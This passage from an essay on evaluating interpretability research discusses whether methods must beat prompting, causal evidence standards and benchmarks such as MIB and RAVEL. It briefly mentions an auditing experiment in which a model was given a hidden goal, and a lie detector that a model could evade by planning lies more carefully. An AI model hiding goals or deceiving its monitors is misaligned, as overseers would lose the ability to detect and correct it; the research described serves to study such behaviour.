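In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects for a different reason. Working with a model's internals takes more effort than prompting, yet the pragmatic standard requires it to beat prompting. Researchers will therefore keep methods that beat prompting and drop those that only explain the model. The work may then both lose to simpler methods and explain nothing. Yogesh's example is a 2026 method from Anthropic that trains a language model to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic acknowledges that such a description could include things the activation doesn't contain, and that nobody can trace which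 part of the activation produced it.

Bhalla and colleagues' results support the first half of this criticism, since every interpretability method they tried performed worse than prompting. The second half is harder to establish from one example. The DeepMind team's partial answer is that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. A method that finds the goal has revealed something about the model, though perhaps not how the model works.

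### Judging claims by their evidence

Two other proposals are about what a researcher may conclude, whether or not the conclusion is useful. Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. To count as reproducible, an interpretation should give the same result when the experiment is repeated and also hold on inputs unlike those that suggested it.

Suppose a neuron in a translation model is active whenever the model picks a masculine word for a doctor. If all the doctors in the data are men, the neuron could represent doctors or it could represent men. Only the first would suggest that the model infers gender from a profession, and no test on the same data can distinguish them. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which an SAE feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, didn't carry over to ordinary web text. If interpretations had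 to hold across datasets, much of the work on neurons in BERT would have failed early, because the neurons' apparent meanings changed with the dataset.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) instead matches each claim to the evidence it needs, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung is association, or what goes together with what. The next is intervention, or what happens when somebody changes something. The highest is the counterfactual, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. According to the paper, researchers often use the language of interventions and counterfactuals to describe evidence of association.

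A probe's accuracy belongs on the lowest rung and a patching result on the second. This way of matching claims to evidence suits a field with several communities because they don't have to share a metric. Probing researchers can keep reporting accuracy as long as they claim no more than the lowest rung supports.

As the paper says, however, being on the right rung isn't enough. The evidence also has to single out one answer. Méloux and colleagues, for example, intervened on a tiny network but couldn't determine which of 85 circuits it used.

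### The case against a single standard

MIB gives a reason to doubt that one number could be enough. It needed two metrics for circuits alone, and they ranked methods differently. It also points out that the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task. If that prompt replaces one of the names in an IOI sentence with a random name, the circuit has to choose between the right name and a random one, which isn't the same as producing the right name. Fixing the prompts makes scores comparable, but it also fixes the question, so a researcher with a different question may get a low score for a good method. Barez and colleagues propose a framework with five dimensions instead of a single number.

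A shared score can also become a target. Mueller and colleagues chose two little-studied tasks partly because working on the same few tasks encourages narrow improvements. A private test set stops people from fitting a method to particular prompts, but it doesn't correct a flaw in the metric. DAS shows how a method could benefit from such a flaw. It trains on interventions, so it does very well on tests that use them, and only a control task revealed how much of its lead in CausalGym came from that training. The DeepMind team gives the same warning about its own proxy tasks. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes that it should lie could pass a benchmark but miss any lie the model plans more carefully.

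These are good reasons to keep several measures, but not to report them in separate papers on separate models. Bhalla and colleagues had to measure both probe accuracy and steering in the same study to see that accurate probes steered badly.

### The same facts in the same model

None of the benchmarks described here scores reading, mechanism and editing for the same facts in the same model. RAVEL comes closest. It uses thousands of facts about cities and other entities to test whether an intervention changes one fact and leaves others intact. But it scores probes only by the interventions made with them, doesn't require a circuit and doesn't edit the model's weights.

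Individual experiments have combined methods from two of the three fields. Hase and colleagues compared causal tracing with edit success, and Guo and colleagues used probes to choose which layers to edit. A benchmark could cover all three fields by recording, for each fact, how selectively a probe decodes it, how much of the answer a circuit recovers, and whether a weight edit still works after the question format changes and the model is retrained. Researchers could then calculate how well each score for a fact predicts the others.
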